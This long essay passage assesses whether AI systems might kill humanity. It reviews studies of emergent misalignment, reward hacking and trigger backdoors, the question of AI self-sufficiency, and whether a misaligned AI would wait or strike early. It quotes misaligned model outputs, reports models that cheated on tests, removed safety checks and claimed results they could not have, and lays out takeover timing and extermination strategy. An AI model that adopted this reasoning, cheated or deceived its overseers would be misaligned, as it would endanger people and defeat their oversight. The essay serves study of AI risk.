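- States: countries program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line. One border violation sets off a chain of counterattacks that becomes a global war.
- Institutions: a robotics company fighting its own government releases a pathogen and tries to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip, but the negotiations fail.
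- Individuals: groups of people who want humanity dead rehearse with their AI systems in a simulated world until the plan works, then carry it out.
- AI: two AI systems take over with the help of human allies. They keep the survivors happy until machines can run the economy alone, then harvest them for fuel and building materials.

An event belongs in the first category that fits it. If a man orders an AI to kill everyone, the event therefore belongs in the category for individuals, even if the AI does nearly all the work. Killing also counts as intentional if the attacker meant to kill only some people and the deaths spread, as in the stories about states and the robotics company.

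Only the story about individuals includes anyone who wants everybody dead, and their motives vary. Some want to punish humanity for past evils or to feel ultimate power over others. Others want to end suffering or give AI a fresh start, so for them the deaths are a means. The AI systems in the last story intend to kill only because they have a use for the bodies. Critch and Tsimerman's scheme is useful for asking who must be stopped, but it doesn't separate killers who might accept an alternative from those who never would.

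A developer who doesn't want human extinction could also train an AI to want deaths. A government might reward a military AI for killing as many enemy soldiers as possible, expecting that it won't want anyone else dead. Whether that expectation is right depends on how far lessons learned in one setting spread to others, and experiments on language models have shown that they can spread surprisingly far.

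### How training on bad code produced hostile answers

In 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues found that teaching a model one bad habit could make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving it a small amount of extra training on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Neither the requests nor the answers mentioned the flaws or harming humanity.

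The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the published study. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original model. On a larger set of questions, the rate was 5.9 percent, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). When the researchers asked for philosophical thoughts, the model answered that AIs should rule the world and enslave humans. When a user said she was tired of her husband, it suggested baking him muffins with antifreeze.

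The team then looked for the cause. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two comparison models that showed no misalignment. One was trained on the same requests with secure code, and the other on the same insecure code, but with users asking for it for teaching purposes. The second result is more revealing because the assistant's answers were identical and only the apparent reason for them had changed. The misaligned model seems to have learned something like "I am the kind of assistant that secretly harms its users".

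The 20 percent covers all kinds of bad answers, including dangerous advice and scams, so the share that called for killing or enslaving humanity must have been smaller. Those answers also don't all express a wish for extinction, since enslaving people requires keeping them alive. When the researchers asked the model for its wish, it replied, "I wish I could kill humans who are dangerous to me." It explained that this would keep it safe and let it function freely, which is also the chess robot's reason for stopping the roboticist.

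One answer came closer to hatred for its own sake. Futurism reports that the model admired the AI in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth and I Must Scream", which wipes out most of humanity and tortures the last five people forever "out of spite and hatred". The model had clearly taken this motive from fiction, and even Ellison's AI keeps those five people alive so that it has someone to torture.

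### What changes inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable ideas. They compared the features before and after training on bad code or bad advice, and picked out 1,000 whose activity had risen. Then they artificially turned up each one in the original model to see which made it misbehave.

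The feature with the strongest effect, named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Several other strong features related to sarcasm or satire. Some reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

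Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters, including villains, from the text it first trains on. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad medical advice, so training the model on such advice makes it act more like a villain in other ways too. They found a similar effect with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. These scores carry very little information about how villains behave, so the model probably learned that from the earlier text.

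In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Training on bad legal, medical or security advice made these models give misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time. In the largest model, turning up a single feature raised the rate to 62 percent. Most of the features that caused misalignment involved a desire for power and control and a view of ethical limits as obstacles. One produced the line "One world, one people, all worshipping me", which is again a goal that requires people to exist.

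To see where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated them. They found stories about villains, accounts of coercion and abuse, and descriptions of characters on fan sites. Training on these human-written pages did not reliably make a model malicious. The highest rate of malicious answers was under 5 percent, and nearly a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Training on questions and answers that another AI wrote from the same material produced a rate of about 10 percent, compared with 4 percent for questions and answers based on randomly chosen pages. One of the researchers' interpretations is that the extra training attaches an existing character to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one.

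This interpretation fits the finding in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) that a model's internal activity before the harmful training could help predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. The evidence about web pages is more tentative, because Vetter and colleagues didn't have the models' real training data and used a similar public collection instead. They also didn't test whether removing such pages would prevent the problem.

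### Whether it could happen by accident, and how easily it reverses

Reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, is a more realistic cause than training on thousands of examples of bad code, which few developers would do deliberately. A model might, for example, change the tests that check its program. Wang and colleagues studied a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on about 80 percent of its programming tasks, and a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating. Both scored 0 percent on the main test of misalignment, but they were more likely than models that hadn't learned to cheat to claim results from tools they couldn't use and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. The toxic persona was also more active in the cheating version of GPT-4o.

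In these experiments, cheating led to deception and sabotage but not to talk of killing people. Vetter and colleagues cite later studies in which flawed rewards, and even some that looked harmless, caused emergent misalignment. A developer could therefore plausibly produce a hostile model by mistake through reward hacking, but how hostile it becomes probably depends on the model and the kind of cheating.

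The effect can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. But on a broader set of tests, some bad behavior remained above its original level even after more training.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, found less complete recovery in three sizes of GPT-4.1. They trained the models on wrong answers to trivia questions, then on the right ones, and scored each model's most harmful answer out of ten attempts on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest model's average rose to 0.80 after the wrong answers and fell to 0.18 after the right ones. The average across all three sizes fell only from 0.71 to 0.43.

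Vaugrante and colleagues also asked the models to choose between harmless and harmful intentions. The models chose harm about 92 percent of the time after the wrong trivia answers and about 9 percent after the right ones. In the smaller models, then, stated intentions improved much more than behavior, so asking a model whether it still wants to hurt people could give a developer false confidence.

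### A role or a goal

An AI can give a hostile answer without wishing to do harm. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much research on human-like misbehavior in AI doesn't do enough to exclude simpler explanations. The same sentence could come from a model that is confused about its instructions, playing a part, completing a familiar story or pursuing a real internal goal. Asking a model what it would do as ruler of the world, for example, practically invites it to play a part.

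The measurements are also unreliable. Gupta and colleagues had different AI judges score the same answers under slightly different rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They then trained a small model on harmless but odd material. The rate was 5.9 percent after training on unpopular artistic preferences and 4.5 percent after training on toilet-themed texts. Some of what looks like malice may therefore result from any unusual training. This doesn't explain the results with insecure code, since the teaching version contained the same odd answers and produced no misalignment.

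So far, the misaligned models have behaved much more like they are playing a role than pursuing a stable goal. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that the same model sometimes gives a nice response and sometimes a malicious one. "They're not coherent," he said. An AI that wanted to exterminate humanity would also have good reason not to say so to a researcher who asked an innocent question.

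If an AI agent releases a pathogen while playing a villain, people die just as they would if it wanted to kill them. The difference between playing a villain and having a villain's motives matters more for whether the agent can finish a long project. Suppose that killing everyone takes ten steps and the agent has an independent 20 percent chance of playing the villain at each one. The chance that it does so at all ten is about one in ten million.

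But each step would depend on the earlier ones, because a language model reads its own earlier output and continues in the same vein. A plan written in a villain's voice makes later steps more likely to be in that voice too. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. According to The Decoder, the model was misaligned only when the trigger was present. If a trigger stayed in an agent's instructions for the whole project, it might keep the model in the same character throughout, and testers who didn't know the trigger could miss the problem.

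An AI playing a role from fiction would also be harder to bargain with than the calculating AI in Carlsmith's framework. A model playing a vengeful machine might refuse even a very good offer because vengeful machines in stories usually do. It could even attack with no real chance of success if the story seemed to go that way. A system that learned from human stories could imitate hatred of humans even though instrumental convergence doesn't predict it.

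### Goals about humans, spite and false beliefs

The more speculative possibilities concern AIs that have goals of their own. If training goes wrong, the resulting goal might well be about humans, unlike the standard example of making paperclips. Language models learn from human writing, and developers reward them for following human instructions and pleasing human judges. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about AI intent, the trouble starts when AI systems that imitate people acquire a human-like desire to survive.

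Most goals about humans require humans to exist. An AI that wanted praise above everything else might drug people to get it, but it would need them alive. A goal defined by the absence of something is more dangerous. If an AI trained to reduce customer complaints came to want a world without complaints, it could fully achieve that by killing everyone. The deaths would still be a means, as they are for Smart's world-exploder. In principle the AI would also accept a world of contented people, but it might never trust them to stay contented.

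Spite is a wish to harm others even when doing so also harms oneself. An AI might learn it from games in which one player's loss is always the other's gain. If training rewarded the AI for beating opponents, it could come to value their losses directly and keep doing so when both sides could benefit. It could also pick up spite from human writing, or adopt a desire for retribution to make its threats credible, as Shulman suggested.

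A spiteful AI would want harm as an end, but not necessarily extinction. Like the survey respondents who wanted evil people to suffer forever, it would want its victims to suffer, which requires keeping them alive. This would make it less likely to kill all humans, though the outcome could be worse than extinction for the people involved.

An AI might also kill people because its understanding of the world had broken down. It might decide that the people it deals with are characters in a training exercise and kill them as casually as someone would in a video game. Or an AI that wanted to protect people might change its idea of a person to include software and exclude human bodies. Neither AI would want human deaths for their own sake. Better evidence might correct the first AI's mistake, but until then it would see no value in offers from people it believed were only characters.

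One reply is that an AI capable of reflecting on its goals would probably drop such a specific wish. If it discovered that it hated humans only because of a few thousand bits of bad code, it might regard the hatred as a defect. Similarly, a person who learned that a brain tumor was causing his violent urges would probably want the tumor removed, because the urges conflict with nearly everything else he cares about.

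This is a good reply for an AI with many other values, since such an AI can judge one value by the rest. The reply is weaker if the destructive wish outweighs everything else. The chess robot wouldn't give up chess on learning that a programmer had picked the game at random, because giving it up would mean winning fewer games. An AI could also act before reflecting much, especially if somebody had ordered it to act.

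Reflection could remove good motives as well. Greenblatt and Christiano hope that an AI will pick up a slight concern for humans from its training. That concern would be as accidental as the hatred, and nearly as specific. If an AI discards every wish it can trace to a quirk of its training, it might lose both the hatred and the concern, and then kill people out of indifference.

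## Whether an AI could survive without living humans

An AI runs on chips, and people make the chips, repair the power stations and mine the raw materials for both. If an AI killed all these people before it could do their work itself, it would stop running soon afterwards and fail at almost any goal that takes longer than a few weeks.

A terminal destroyer, whether a person or an AI, might accept dying along with everyone else.

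The invented example comparing a takeover with an extinction-level attack assumed that the AI could survive without living humans. Once a new technology had raised the attack's chance of success to 28 percent, the attack was worth 28 to the AI and a bloodless takeover was worth 27. If the AI isn't sure it could keep itself running after the attack, we have to multiply the 28 by its chance of doing so. It would then attack only if it was more than 96 percent sure. At 50 percent, the attack would be worth 14, about half as much as the takeover.

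The AIs that Goldstein describes would probably still need people, while the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would not, so part of their disagreement is about how long AIs will depend on people.

### Why killing everyone could be suicide for an AI

In *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, written for the research organization AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger argues that a transformative AI (TAI), meaning one powerful enough to change society profoundly, might not survive if it killed all humans. He was answering a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. Heninger replies that the AI wouldn't necessarily have won, because both sides can lose a conflict.

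He starts with electricity. Data centers draw it from a grid, and people run the power plants that supply it. The plants have many parts that break, and somebody has to make the replacements, usually in a factory that also needs people and power.

The chips wear out too. Heninger estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most advanced AI, lasts about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in history, with a few key companies at each step, scattered across the world. Much of their engineers' knowledge is tacit, learned through apprenticeship and experience rather than written down, and other organizations have found it hard to copy.

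A very intelligent AI might work all this out. But until it had done the work, it would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as ours would help a lot, but most people have such hands and couldn't run a chip factory without years of training.

The AI could practice first, but Heninger thinks people would be much more likely to notice that. It's easier to tell whether a superintelligence is making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid than whether it's lying about its goals, which is hard to detect. The AI could also try to enslave or persuade the people who have the skills, but it would need many of them to cooperate, in many countries, which is harder than winning over a few.

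An AI might not care whether it survived. Heninger accepts that his argument wouldn't apply to an AI without long-term goals, but he points out that such an AI would also have less reason to seek power and kill people. He adds that some humans commit murder-suicide, so an AI might still kill people without caring about its own survival, though this seems a smaller problem than killing for power.

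The point about detection looks like the weakest step, because an AI may not need to practice in secret. If companies pay AIs to run factories and power plants, the AIs can learn the work openly.

One reader of Heninger's post objected that an AI capable of killing everybody in an instant would surely have secured its independence first. That is probably true of an AI that plans carefully. Another reader worried about a more capable successor to ChaosGPT that plays the part of an evil AI without thinking it through. It seizes computers, communications and power, with dire results for humanity, and later needs maintenance that nobody is left to do. Heninger's argument gives no reason to expect an AI like that to hold back.

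### Whether a few robots could start again

Critics also question whether the AI would have to keep today's industry going. It might let most of that industry collapse, then rebuild from whatever survived.

Suppose everybody dies at once, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann on one chip, with a solar panel and two robots it operates remotely. The robots collect chips and panels from nearby houses, and later from data centers. Each new chip can run another copy of the AI, and the robots can build more robots from salvaged parts. None of this needs the grid. Solar panels last for 25 years or more, and the critics think GPUs could last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust, much longer than Heninger estimated.

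The AI would then have decades to relearn how to make chips. It could also use simpler methods than ours, since human companies designed their supply chains to be cheap rather than simple. For instance, drawing circuits with a beam of electrons is far slower than the light-based printing that leading factories use, but the critics say the machines are much easier to build. An AI with no competitors or deadline might fill square kilometers of warehouse with these machines, though no company would.

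A robot made from scrap may be clumsier and less reliable than the one that built it, and building it wears out the original. The number of robots will grow only if each one builds, on average, more than one working robot before it breaks down. Starting with two robots, an average of 1.5 gives about 115 after ten generations, while an average of 0.9 leaves, on average, less than one. A single accident could also end the project while there are only two robots. A thousand surviving factory robots would have much better odds, so the scenario becomes more plausible as robots become more common.

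Whether an AI could survive without living humans also depends on how much computing power it needs. If one chip can run a mind like von Neumann's, chips salvaged from data centers could support an enormous workforce. If operating each robot takes thousands of the best chips, the AI needs a large, working data center and enough electricity to run it from the first day.

Tacit knowledge is the hardest part to judge. A reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* doubted that humans have any skill a future AI couldn't recover, if the AI knew the skill had existed and could see and handle things at least as well as people can. The AI would have our machines and manuals to study, but it would have to learn without human help before its salvaged chips ran out.

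An AI might well recover after killing everyone, but it would be foolish to rely on recovering if it had any safer route to its goals. Killing everyone would appeal most to an AI that expected people to shut it down anyway, since it would have little to lose.

### What self-sufficiency would involve

In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed the term "self-sufficient AI population" for a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots, power plants and factories, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She offered it as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", a term that people apply to very different things.

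Just to keep running, the AIs would have to keep repairing and replacing their hardware. To grow, they could first make their software more efficient and fit more copies onto the same chips, but eventually they would need more hardware. They might have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power stations for the chips. They would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, and cope with pollution from their own industry and rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to require science far beyond what humans know.

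This definition requires more than intelligence. An AI capable of running a power station might not survive the sudden deaths of the people who still did that work if no robots were in place to take over. Cotra expects that once AIs can do every part of the work, AI companies and chip makers will race to automate it, and that regulation and other obstacles will delay them by no more than a couple of years.

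She chose the milestone partly because it bears directly on extinction. Misaligned AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last human, or they would destroy themselves too. But she also thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical work. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* makes the same distinction. Without robots, an AI could kill everyone and itself, or rule the world by enslaving people. It needs robots only if it wants to rule a world without people.

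In an earlier paper, *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) tried to estimate how far away self-sufficiency was. He listed 21 technologies that AIs would need, such as self-repair, energy supply and finding raw materials, and asked several language models to rate how hard each would be to develop. He concluded that complete independence could take more than a century given the technology of the time, though human help could shorten this a lot. The opinions of 2024 language models are poor evidence about robotics decades or a century later.

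Yamakawa argues that as long as AIs need human labor, people have something to trade, and they might delay AIs' self-sufficiency to keep that advantage. He warns that an AI that wanted to survive could treat such a delay as a hostile act. The dispute would resemble the one over the Finnish islands in Fearon's account of war.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

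Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world take longer than people expect. Six years earlier he had visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere, though he can't think of any technical breakthrough it needed. Similarly, Waymo's self-driving software already handled about 99 percent of situations correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

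Lee thinks humanoid robots break down too often and have much worse hands than ours, which have many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. A human body can work for decades with food and rest, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out isn't worth buying. Even after somebody builds a prototype with all the abilities of a human, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

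Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than hardware does. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, so better software could make many existing machines useful. She asked Lee whether they should simply extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the hardware was good enough and production was doubling every year. He agreed that manufacturing costs fall quite predictably once production takes off, but said that the time needed to make robots reliable does not fall as predictably.

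The number of robots needed could by itself be an obstacle to Cotra's forecast. If companies make 10,000 robots this year and double production annually, they will have made about 10 million in total after ten years and will pass 100 million in the fourteenth. To reach 100 million in ten years, production would have to multiply by more than two and a half every year, even if no robots wore out. Annual doubling could supply in time the millions of bodies that Cotra thinks an AI civilization of reasonable size would need, but Lee's 100 million would probably come too late.

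They also disagreed about tacit knowledge. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies will already have trained AIs on this work, because automating it is profitable, and that future AIs may learn well enough to start a new job badly and improve by trial and error.

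Lee wasn't convinced that automating a chip factory would pay so well, since its owner might save some salaries without making chips much faster. Cotra replied that demand for AI chips is growing faster than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, can supply them, and that this puts great pressure on everyone to build more factories. Her answer is persuasive for chip factories but less so for the thousands of ordinary products they depend on, where nobody has the same incentive. She expects general-purpose robots to make those products, much as language models learned coding, conversation and history together.

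Cotra thinks a superintelligence could avoid needing a large robot workforce by directing laboratory research toward tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough clever AIs would probably find some solution, but thinks it could take decades. Neither can offer much evidence, and this disagreement explains some of the difference between their forecasts.

### What robots can do now

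Cotra said she would lengthen her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next couple of years. The field has since made some progress. On November 10, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for turning camera images and instructions into robot movements. DeepMind tried it on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot picked up metal brackets lying loose in bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time.

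凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that this was a proof of concept and that DeepMind didn't disclose how long the trial ran, how many attempts it included or how fast the line moved. A 4 percent failure rate is fine when a worker is nearby to correct the robot's mistakes. Without that help, the robot would complete 20 such tasks in a row only 44 percent of the time, unless it could notice its mistakes and try again.

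Progress on other tasks was large but uneven. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the success rate at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0 with the previous model to 93 percent. The rate rose from 29 to 75 percent for moving a hanging cup to a table, and from 0 to 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Robots that fail at sweeping about half the time are not reliable enough to maintain a power station alone, but the rate of improvement supports Cotra's suspicion that better software can enable robot bodies to do much more.

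General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent. In Anthropic's own tests, models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but they did much better when they supervised a separate controller already trained to move the body. Even the leading models could not control a humanoid robot without such a controller, though newer models had made real gains. A rogue AI that seized a warehouse of robots would therefore benefit if they came with these controllers installed.

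Experts have also sometimes been too pessimistic about progress in robotics. The roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought home robots were 15 years away, devised a "Humanoid Olympic Games" whose events ranged from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt. Robots beat his test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

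These results provide little evidence about Lee's other concern, because a factory trial of undisclosed length doesn't show how soon a robot's elbow would wear out or what repairs would cost over ten years. Lee said he would watch the number of humanoids, their cost and how easy they are to repair. He would take a rapid rise in numbers as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs to suit the robots' clumsy hands.

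### How many people an AI would still need

Self-sufficiency is unlikely to arrive all at once. Cotra expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how hard it would be to replace the few humans still involved. She therefore suggests tracking an easier milestone, the number of living people that an AI population needs. She guesses that the number today is tens of millions.

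An AI may come to need less human expertise while it still depends on human physical labor. In the debate, Cotra and Lee discussed workers who wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them exactly what to do. The workers wouldn't have to know how a chip factory operates, because the AI would. Lee thought a whole society could in theory run like this a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

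Cotra asked whether an AI might manage with millions of robots and only a few thousand people to do what the robots couldn't. Lee thought a few thousand was far too few, because even if a robot does 99 percent of a job, somebody must be there for the rest, and the jobs are all over the world. If a vital material comes from a mine in Chile, there has to be a person at that mine. He expected such a society to need tens of millions of people, though he wasn't sure of the figure.

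The number of people an AI needs may matter more to the comparison between disempowerment and extinction than the date when it becomes completely self-sufficient. If it needs every skilled worker, it has to keep most of the economy going, along with the farms, hospitals and schools that the economy relies on. But if it needs only 40 million people, or half a percent of humanity, it would have a strong reason not to kill everyone but much less reason to spare the other 99.5 percent, especially if they were trying to shut it down.

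An AI would need more people than there are jobs to fill, because workers have to eat and they get sick. They might also refuse to work for something that had killed their families. These are reasons for an AI to keep more people alive and under control, but not to give them any power. Dependence on human labor therefore protects humanity from extinction better than it protects individuals from death or enslavement.

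If an AI needed tens of millions of people to maintain it, persuading or forcing them to cooperate would be a huge and very visible undertaking. Cotra points out that if it needed only a few thousand, they could be people it had coerced or volunteers who had changed sides. Once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI could come close to wiping out humanity and still have enough people to maintain it.

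A reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* expected even a greedy AI to keep some humans alive, possibly for several generations, because this would be the quickest and least resource-intensive way for it to become independent and then reach the rest of the galaxy. That reason for keeping them alive would last only as long as the AI needed their work. Whether humans survived after that would depend on whether the AI cared about them even slightly, a question Greenblatt and Yudkowsky disputed.

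### What it would take to kill everyone

In a 2025 study, RAND researchers asked whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could do it. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Working with an engineer and a mathematician, he tried to disprove the team's hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They didn't consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they didn't count the collapse of civilization as success for the AI.

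They examined nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate. They concluded that nuclear war would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. They couldn't rule out extinction by disease, but a few thousand people might be enough to revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000, many of them in isolated places that the AI would have to find and reach. They judged that extreme heating could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable, though it was unclear what part an AI would play in causing it.

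From these cases the team drew four requirements. An AI would need:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of the four abilities. They thought success would be immensely difficult but not impossible, and that developers might create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development over such an uncertain danger. He recommends measures that would also help against other threats, such as reducing the number of nuclear weapons, improving pandemic monitoring and researching AI safety.

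The last requirement means that even a terminal destroyer, an AI that hated humanity and was happy to die, would have to keep running until it had finished. In the pandemic scenario, it would have to hunt down isolated communities after most people had died. By then, according to the passage of the study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the infrastructure it runs on "would almost certainly shut down". Until AIs are self-sufficient, such an AI could probably kill billions of people but would struggle to kill the last few hundred thousand.

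Critics of the study object that it considered only three methods, while a superintelligence might find others. This is true of any study of the subject, and a list of known methods still helps in deciding what to guard. Their stronger objection is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI could likewise take control with a small fraction of the deaths that the study considered. No one could then stop it from killing the survivors by any method, over centuries if necessary.

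If that is right, the study's obstacles apply mainly to an AI that attacks before it has taken control. An AI already in charge wouldn't have to hide anything, and it could keep its human workers until robots replaced them. The Dutch example also shows why such an AI might never exterminate humans, since the occupiers had what they wanted once the country surrendered.

Vermeer writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, expect an AI to cause human extinction as a side effect of industry, without aiming to. The claims are compatible because the team studied attacks on something like the present world, and boiling the oceans with waste heat would take an industry thousands of times larger than today's. An AI would have to avoid heating the planet that much until it no longer needed human workers.

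## Whether an AI would wait or strike early

An AI that can't yet run without human workers would be foolish to kill them. It might also put off any open bid for power, even a bloodless one, because it expects to be stronger later. But waiting makes sense only if the AI will still exist, with the same goals, when the better chance comes. Before then, its developer could retrain or replace it, or a rival AI could take power first. The timing also affects how much warning people get, since an early attempt will probably fail publicly, while an AI that waits may look harmless until it takes power.

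### Reasons to be patient

A misaligned AI that does good work can become more powerful without breaking any rules. Its developer runs more copies of it, customers connect it to their bank accounts and factories, and officials ask its advice. People who have used it for years without trouble check its work less. All of this would make a later takeover easier.

An early failure would throw these gains away. The developer would learn that the AI was misaligned, delete or retrain it, and close whatever security hole it had used. Other companies would look for the same fault in their own models. Because the AI can't undo an attack, waiting leaves it with more options, including attacking later.

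A patient AI also loses very little by waiting. If Greenblatt is right about how little an AI would lose by pausing to spare people, even a ten-year delay would be trivial compared with a one-percentage-point rise in its chance of taking over.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows this reasoning to its conclusion in a detailed fictional scenario with two endings. In the "race" ending, the AI waits. An invented American company, OpenBrain, uses AIs to speed up its AI research while a Chinese competitor tries to catch up. In 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their best model, Agent-4, is misaligned, but the people in charge are afraid of losing their lead and keep using it. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to pursue Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

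Agent-5 cooperates with people for years. It makes its owners rich, advises the government and wins over most of its critics. The leading Chinese AI is misaligned too, and the two systems agree to build a joint successor, which people believe will keep the peace between their countries. Robots build factories that make more robots, with official permission. By 2030 the AI no longer needs human workers. For about three months it expands around the places where people live, covering empty land with factories and solar panels. Then it finds people too much of an obstacle, kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and uses drones to hunt down the survivors.

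Until 2030, this AI would have looked like evidence that a power-seeking AI has better options than wiping out humanity. It earned money, bargained with its rival and gained control without a war. But it had only postponed the killing until it could do without people. So even if an AI would rather wait than strike early, whether people survive depends on what it wants once it no longer needs them.

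The scenario is an illustration, not evidence that events would go this way. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they admit that much of it is guesswork. The last step also requires an AI that wouldn't accept even a tiny loss to spare people. Greenblatt doubts that an AI would be this indifferent, while Yudkowsky expects it.

The other ending shows how waiting can be dangerous for an AI. It starts from roughly the same premises, but the people in charge decide to slow down, and they shut Agent-4 off while it is still waiting for a better moment to act.

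### Reasons to hurry

An AI in training could lose its goals without anybody intending to change them. Suppose it has worked out that it is in training and gives whatever answers score best, while wanting something quite different. Because its real goal no longer affects its answers, training neither pushes the goal to change nor keeps it in place, so the goal might change as a side effect of improvements to something else.

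The AI might learn to steer its own training and keep its goals from changing. But if it has some chance of taking over before it learns to do this, it may have to choose between trying now, with poor odds, and leaving the future to a later version of itself that wants something else.

Developers also replace their models quickly. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and was already testing its successor, Mythos 5.1, by September. If the chess robot's maker builds a better robot that prefers checkers, the new robot's success is worthless to the old one, and the new robot will be harder to beat. A model also faces threats unrelated to its behavior, such as the company going bankrupt or its board canceling the project, and could do little about them.

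Rivals also affect when an AI should strike. An AI that wants the whole universe for chess can't share it with one that wants the whole universe for checkers, so each new AI with such a goal is another possible enemy. Suppose an AI has a 1 percent chance of beating humanity, this chance doubles every year, and the number of equally strong rivals grows by half every year. Only one of these AIs can win. The AI's overall chance rises by a third each year, so it should wait until its chance against humanity stops growing. If instead its chance against humanity grows by half each year and the number of rivals doubles, its overall chance falls by a quarter each year, so it should attack at once even though it will almost certainly lose.

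This means weak, slowly improving AIs could have the most reason to strike early. The first serious attempt might come from a system still worse than people at many tasks, and defenses that would fail against a superintelligence might stop it.

Rival AIs could also agree to wait together, as the American and Chinese systems do in *AI 2027*. Such an alliance would be fragile if each member planned to get rid of the others after they won. Any member could gain people's trust by reporting the rest. An AI that wanted human praise would have an especially good reason to expose a partner that was planning to kill everyone. If one AI came close to winning alone, the others might help people stop it, as Barnett expects.

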